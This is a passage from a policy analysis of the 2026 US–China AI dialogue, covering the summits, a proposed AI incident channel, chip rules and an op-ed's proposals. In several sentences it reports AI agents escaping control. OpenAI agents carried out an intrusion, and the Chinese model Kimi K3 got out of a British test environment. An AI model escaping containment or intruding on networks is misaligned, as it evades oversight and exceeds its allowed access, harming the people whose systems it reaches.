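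China's commerce ministry later confirmed that this was the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round. The ministry's spokesman said China would stay in close contact with the US on follow-up work through the same consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

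The trade talks were a practical venue because the negotiators already knew each other, met regularly and had direct access to their presidents. A new forum might have spent months on procedural arrangements. The Geneva talks of 2024 had no such support. Asia Society notes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration, and attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

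The disadvantage is that a trade negotiator's job is to bargain. Bessent and He Lifeng were discussing tariffs and the future of a trade truce in the same consultations, so either could easily have offered a concession on AI in return for something else. Nobody has shown that they did. But MacCarthy and Schonander wanted an exchange in which neither side had anything to trade, and trade talks seem a very poor setting for that.

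### The Washington summit

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. Before meeting him, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi spoke of managing AI so that it always remains under human control. He also told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*).

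This time both governments put the result in writing, and the two versions are so similar that officials had probably agreed on most of the wording. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh of eight. It says the two countries will use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which says the next exchange will happen "by" November and refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.

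The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China did not use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the name. Trump justified the name by saying that "artificial" means fake.

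The difference is mostly harmless but could cause some confusion. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything, whereas Trump uses it for any AI. A Chinese specialist asked to prepare for a dialogue on super intelligence could reasonably prepare to discuss the distant future, while the Americans wanted to discuss models that were already helping people hack. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams built their glossary to avoid such misunderstandings. Neither government has published a definition of "super intelligence" or of "frontier model", the term Triolo had hoped they would start with.

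It is also unclear who in Beijing runs the dialogue. The commerce ministry had placed the New York talks under the trade consultations, but the foreign ministry listed the AI dialogue separately from trade. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said that the two presidents wanted to make good use of AI "dialogue mechanisms", in the plural, and jointly prevent misuse (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The governments may have meant to move AI out of the trade talks after the first meeting, but they haven't said so.

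The two governments also differed over the dialogue's wider purpose. On September 28, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of it. Bessent was more specific, listing as possible subjects AI agents that escape control and the spread of hacking and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Yeni Şafak reported both statements in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent's list matches the op-ed's concerns well, and Wang's phrase about preventing misuse is compatible with it, but China has not published its own list.

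Trump's remarks after the summit were its least encouraging outcome for anyone who wanted an exchange of methods. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at one to two years. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Taken literally, this would rule out much of what the op-ed proposes. Trump may have been thinking of the models themselves and had no view on testing methods, which nobody had asked him about. His reluctance to add guardrails also matters because MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments only to compare notes and then each act at home, so the results depend on how willing each government is to act. An American expert could bring back an excellent test from Shanghai, and the administration might still have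 no rule requiring a company to use it.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, and some have compared it to the Cold War's red telephone. Bessent described it in November as a direct way for the governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Its most obvious use is to keep one country from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, a risk Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned of in May, as AI Safety in China reports. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, an early call from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating.

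Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to report. It is unclear whether either of two incidents that summer would have led to a call. In July, escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion, which might have counted only if they had reached a Chinese system. In August, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got out of a British test environment, so the United States might have had nothing to report, and Beijing might have learned of the escape from London or the press.

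In a third kind of case, closer to the op-ed's fears, a criminal gang uses a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 to attack American hospitals. The US government would want to know whether China could identify the gang, but China would have no special knowledge of a copy running on somebody else's computer. The channel could still help establish that the Chinese government was not behind the attack, if the Americans believed what they heard.

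A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it to the other. Chinese rules require companies to report some incidents, but American companies have no general federal duty to do so. The United States might have to change its own rules before the channel can work well, a point neither government has mentioned.

The two governments also have not published who would answer a call, how quickly they would have to answer, or what would happen if one side kept quiet about something serious. Enforcement may not be worth much effort, since no penalty would make a government admit to an embarrassing accident. A threshold for when to call would be more useful, because without one, a hesitant official has an easy excuse not to call.

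The channel is separate from the work on military crisis communications, on which the two countries' armed forces agreed at the same summit to conclude a memorandum as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). That would help the AI dialogue, but it requires officials below the leaders with the authority and time to do the work, and neither side has named them.

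### Bessent's speech and the chip rules

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides, in the next stage, to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" that had not yet been released, and to compare ways of keeping people in charge of the technology. He also hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the prepared text, in which he added that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China.

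Bessent's promise is the nearest any official has come to the op-ed's proposal that experts compare ways of red teaming models. It is broader than that proposal, because "evaluating and testing" could also cover reliability, bias or how well a chatbot follows the law. It came six weeks after Trump said he was not looking to open things up to China. Bessent may have persuaded him that testing methods were a different matter, or may have been more optimistic than Trump was.

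VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. China made no matching promise about testing. The following week, Xi spoke about communication, coordination and human control of AI, which could include an exchange of testing methods but did not commit China to one.

On November 16, six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the change, saying it made no sense to ban the sale of a chip if the same customer could rent it outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US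 relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Bessent's department and the State Department had both helped draft the latest restrictions (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The Americans therefore could not tell their Chinese counterparts that other officials were responsible for chips. That makes it hard to follow MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep export controls out of the talks.

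Despite the rules, Trump and Xi met three days later and promised to cooperate more on AI. Some sceptics had expected Beijing to refuse any serious discussion of safety until Washington eased its controls. The promise is only weak evidence against them, because a general promise is easy to make. A better test would be whether Chinese technical staff attend a meeting on red teaming while Washington is still tightening its controls.

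### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. The US government had not published its own account when the Chinese one came out, so the American version again came from a television interview.

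Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on something more specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that they want people to be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and do not want AI to act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account contains nothing about military decisions, and Xi's statement in it could apply equally to civilian AI, such as self-driving cars. The two versions are compatible, because keeping AI under human control would naturally include weapons.

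The reported understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which concerned only the decision to use them, but official evidence for it is much weaker. Both governments published the 2024 statement in their own summaries, so either can quote it to the other. If an American diplomat complained next year that a new Chinese drone broke the Shenzhen understanding, Beijing could reply that it had never announced one.

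Bessent's wording is also vague. A person could be "involved" in a decision by approving each strike, by monitoring a system with the power to intervene, or by switching on a system that then chooses its own targets. He seems to require human involvement in any decision but to forbid autonomy only in "major" actions, which he did not define. Ships already carry defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, and neither navy is likely to give them up. An understanding that prohibited such weapons would be unrealistic, and one that permitted everything less autonomous might change very little.

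MacCarthy and Schonander had not asked for any of this in May. The leaders seem to have reached an understanding on military AI before their experts began comparing tests, perhaps because agreeing on a principle takes less preparation than a technical exchange.

In the same round of interviews, Bessent again criticised Chinese models. He claimed that any AI-based attack seen today originates with Chinese models that have spread around the world, and he called those models dangerous. He thought America's best defence was to keep its own laboratories ahead, but he denied that the rivalry prevented the two governments from reaching understandings. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco reports the remarks in *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

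He was right that open-weight Chinese models give attackers a capability nobody can withdraw, and tests by CAISI and UK AISI support him. But "any attack" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI's agents carried out an intrusion in July. The exaggeration matters because the case for a dialogue depends on the danger being shared. If every attack came from Chinese models, Washington would have little to discuss with Beijing beyond a complaint about them.

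### Whether the November exchange took place

In September the two governments had promised another AI exchange in November. It is unclear whether they held it as a separate meeting. The Korea Times had assumed that the promise referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said on November 10 that this meeting would advance the dialogue. If the Korea Times was right, the governments kept their promise, but the exchange was part of an hour-long conversation in which the two presidents also had to deal with Taiwan, Iran and farm exports.

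Trade talks were easier to follow. On the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that announcement but no equivalent for AI. Officials may have preferred to hold a first technical exchange on AI quietly, and MacCarthy and Schonander would presumably not mind, but neither government has said publicly whether experts compared testing methods in November.

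The next opportunity is the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come and meet him there, according to Аргументы и факты's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but he told reporters only that China would send someone. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the summit's main subjects as deregulation, energy security and new technologies, so AI would fit the agenda. However, the trade truce expires on January 10, and the two leaders may well spend most of any meeting on that.

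### The op-ed's requests and the results

The table compares what MacCarthy and Schonander wanted with what the two governments had done by early December. The last request comes from their July article.

| Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A government channel | Agreed. The two governments established a dialogue and promised an incident channel, though it is unclear whether the channel works yet. |
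| Technical experts in charge | Not in September, when a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier led the talks. Neither government has published a list of experts. |
| No bargaining over outcomes | Partly. The stated purpose is to exchange views, but the first talks were part of a trade negotiation. |
| Shared testing methods | Promised by Bessent on November 10. China has not publicly matched the promise, and it is unclear whether any exchange has begun. |
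| Separation from trade and export controls | Not in September. The foreign ministry's list suggests a separate dialogue, but Bessent's department works on both AI and chip controls. |

The governments have come closer to the op-ed's proposed topics than to its proposed format. Bessent has mentioned non-state actors, biological weapons and testing before release in his statements. But the governments have not set up the op-ed's main proposal, a group of specialists who meet regularly and have no other business with each other. They could still do so under their agreement to exchange views, without any new negotiation, and a dialogue that began under trade officials need not remain under them.

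The lack of published detail matters less for the dialogue than for the incident channel. Experts comparing tests need privacy more than they need a public statement, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for years. But people who may have to use the channel in an emergency need to know in advance what it is for.

### Whether the op-ed influenced events

There is no sign that the op-ed influenced the two governments. Officials were already considering recurring talks when it appeared. When Bessent explained the dialogue on CNBC, he mentioned Mythos and the growing power of American models but did not mention any outside proposal. MacCarthy and Schonander were responding to the same event as the officials, so some resemblance between their proposal and the dialogue was likely whether or not anyone in the Treasury had read the op-ed in Tech Policy Press.

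The strongest evidence that the op-ed had some influence is Bessent's reference to "best practices" for testing models, which resembles the op-ed's wording about red teaming. But he had already spoken of best practices in his CNBC interview about the May summit. In April, a month before the op-ed, Knight and Singer had also proposed sharing testing methods in an article for Foreign Affairs, which more diplomats read. If an official took the idea from an article, theirs is a more likely source.

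An op-ed can have influence by making an existing idea easier to defend. Seven named writers and two more in Tech Policy Press may have reassured an official who worried about looking soft on China, but that influence would be almost impossible to detect from outside and would belong to the whole group. MacCarthy and Schonander's most distinctive proposals were to put technical experts in charge and to negotiate nothing. Their adoption would have been the best evidence of the pair's own influence, but the governments gave the first talks to their trade negotiators.
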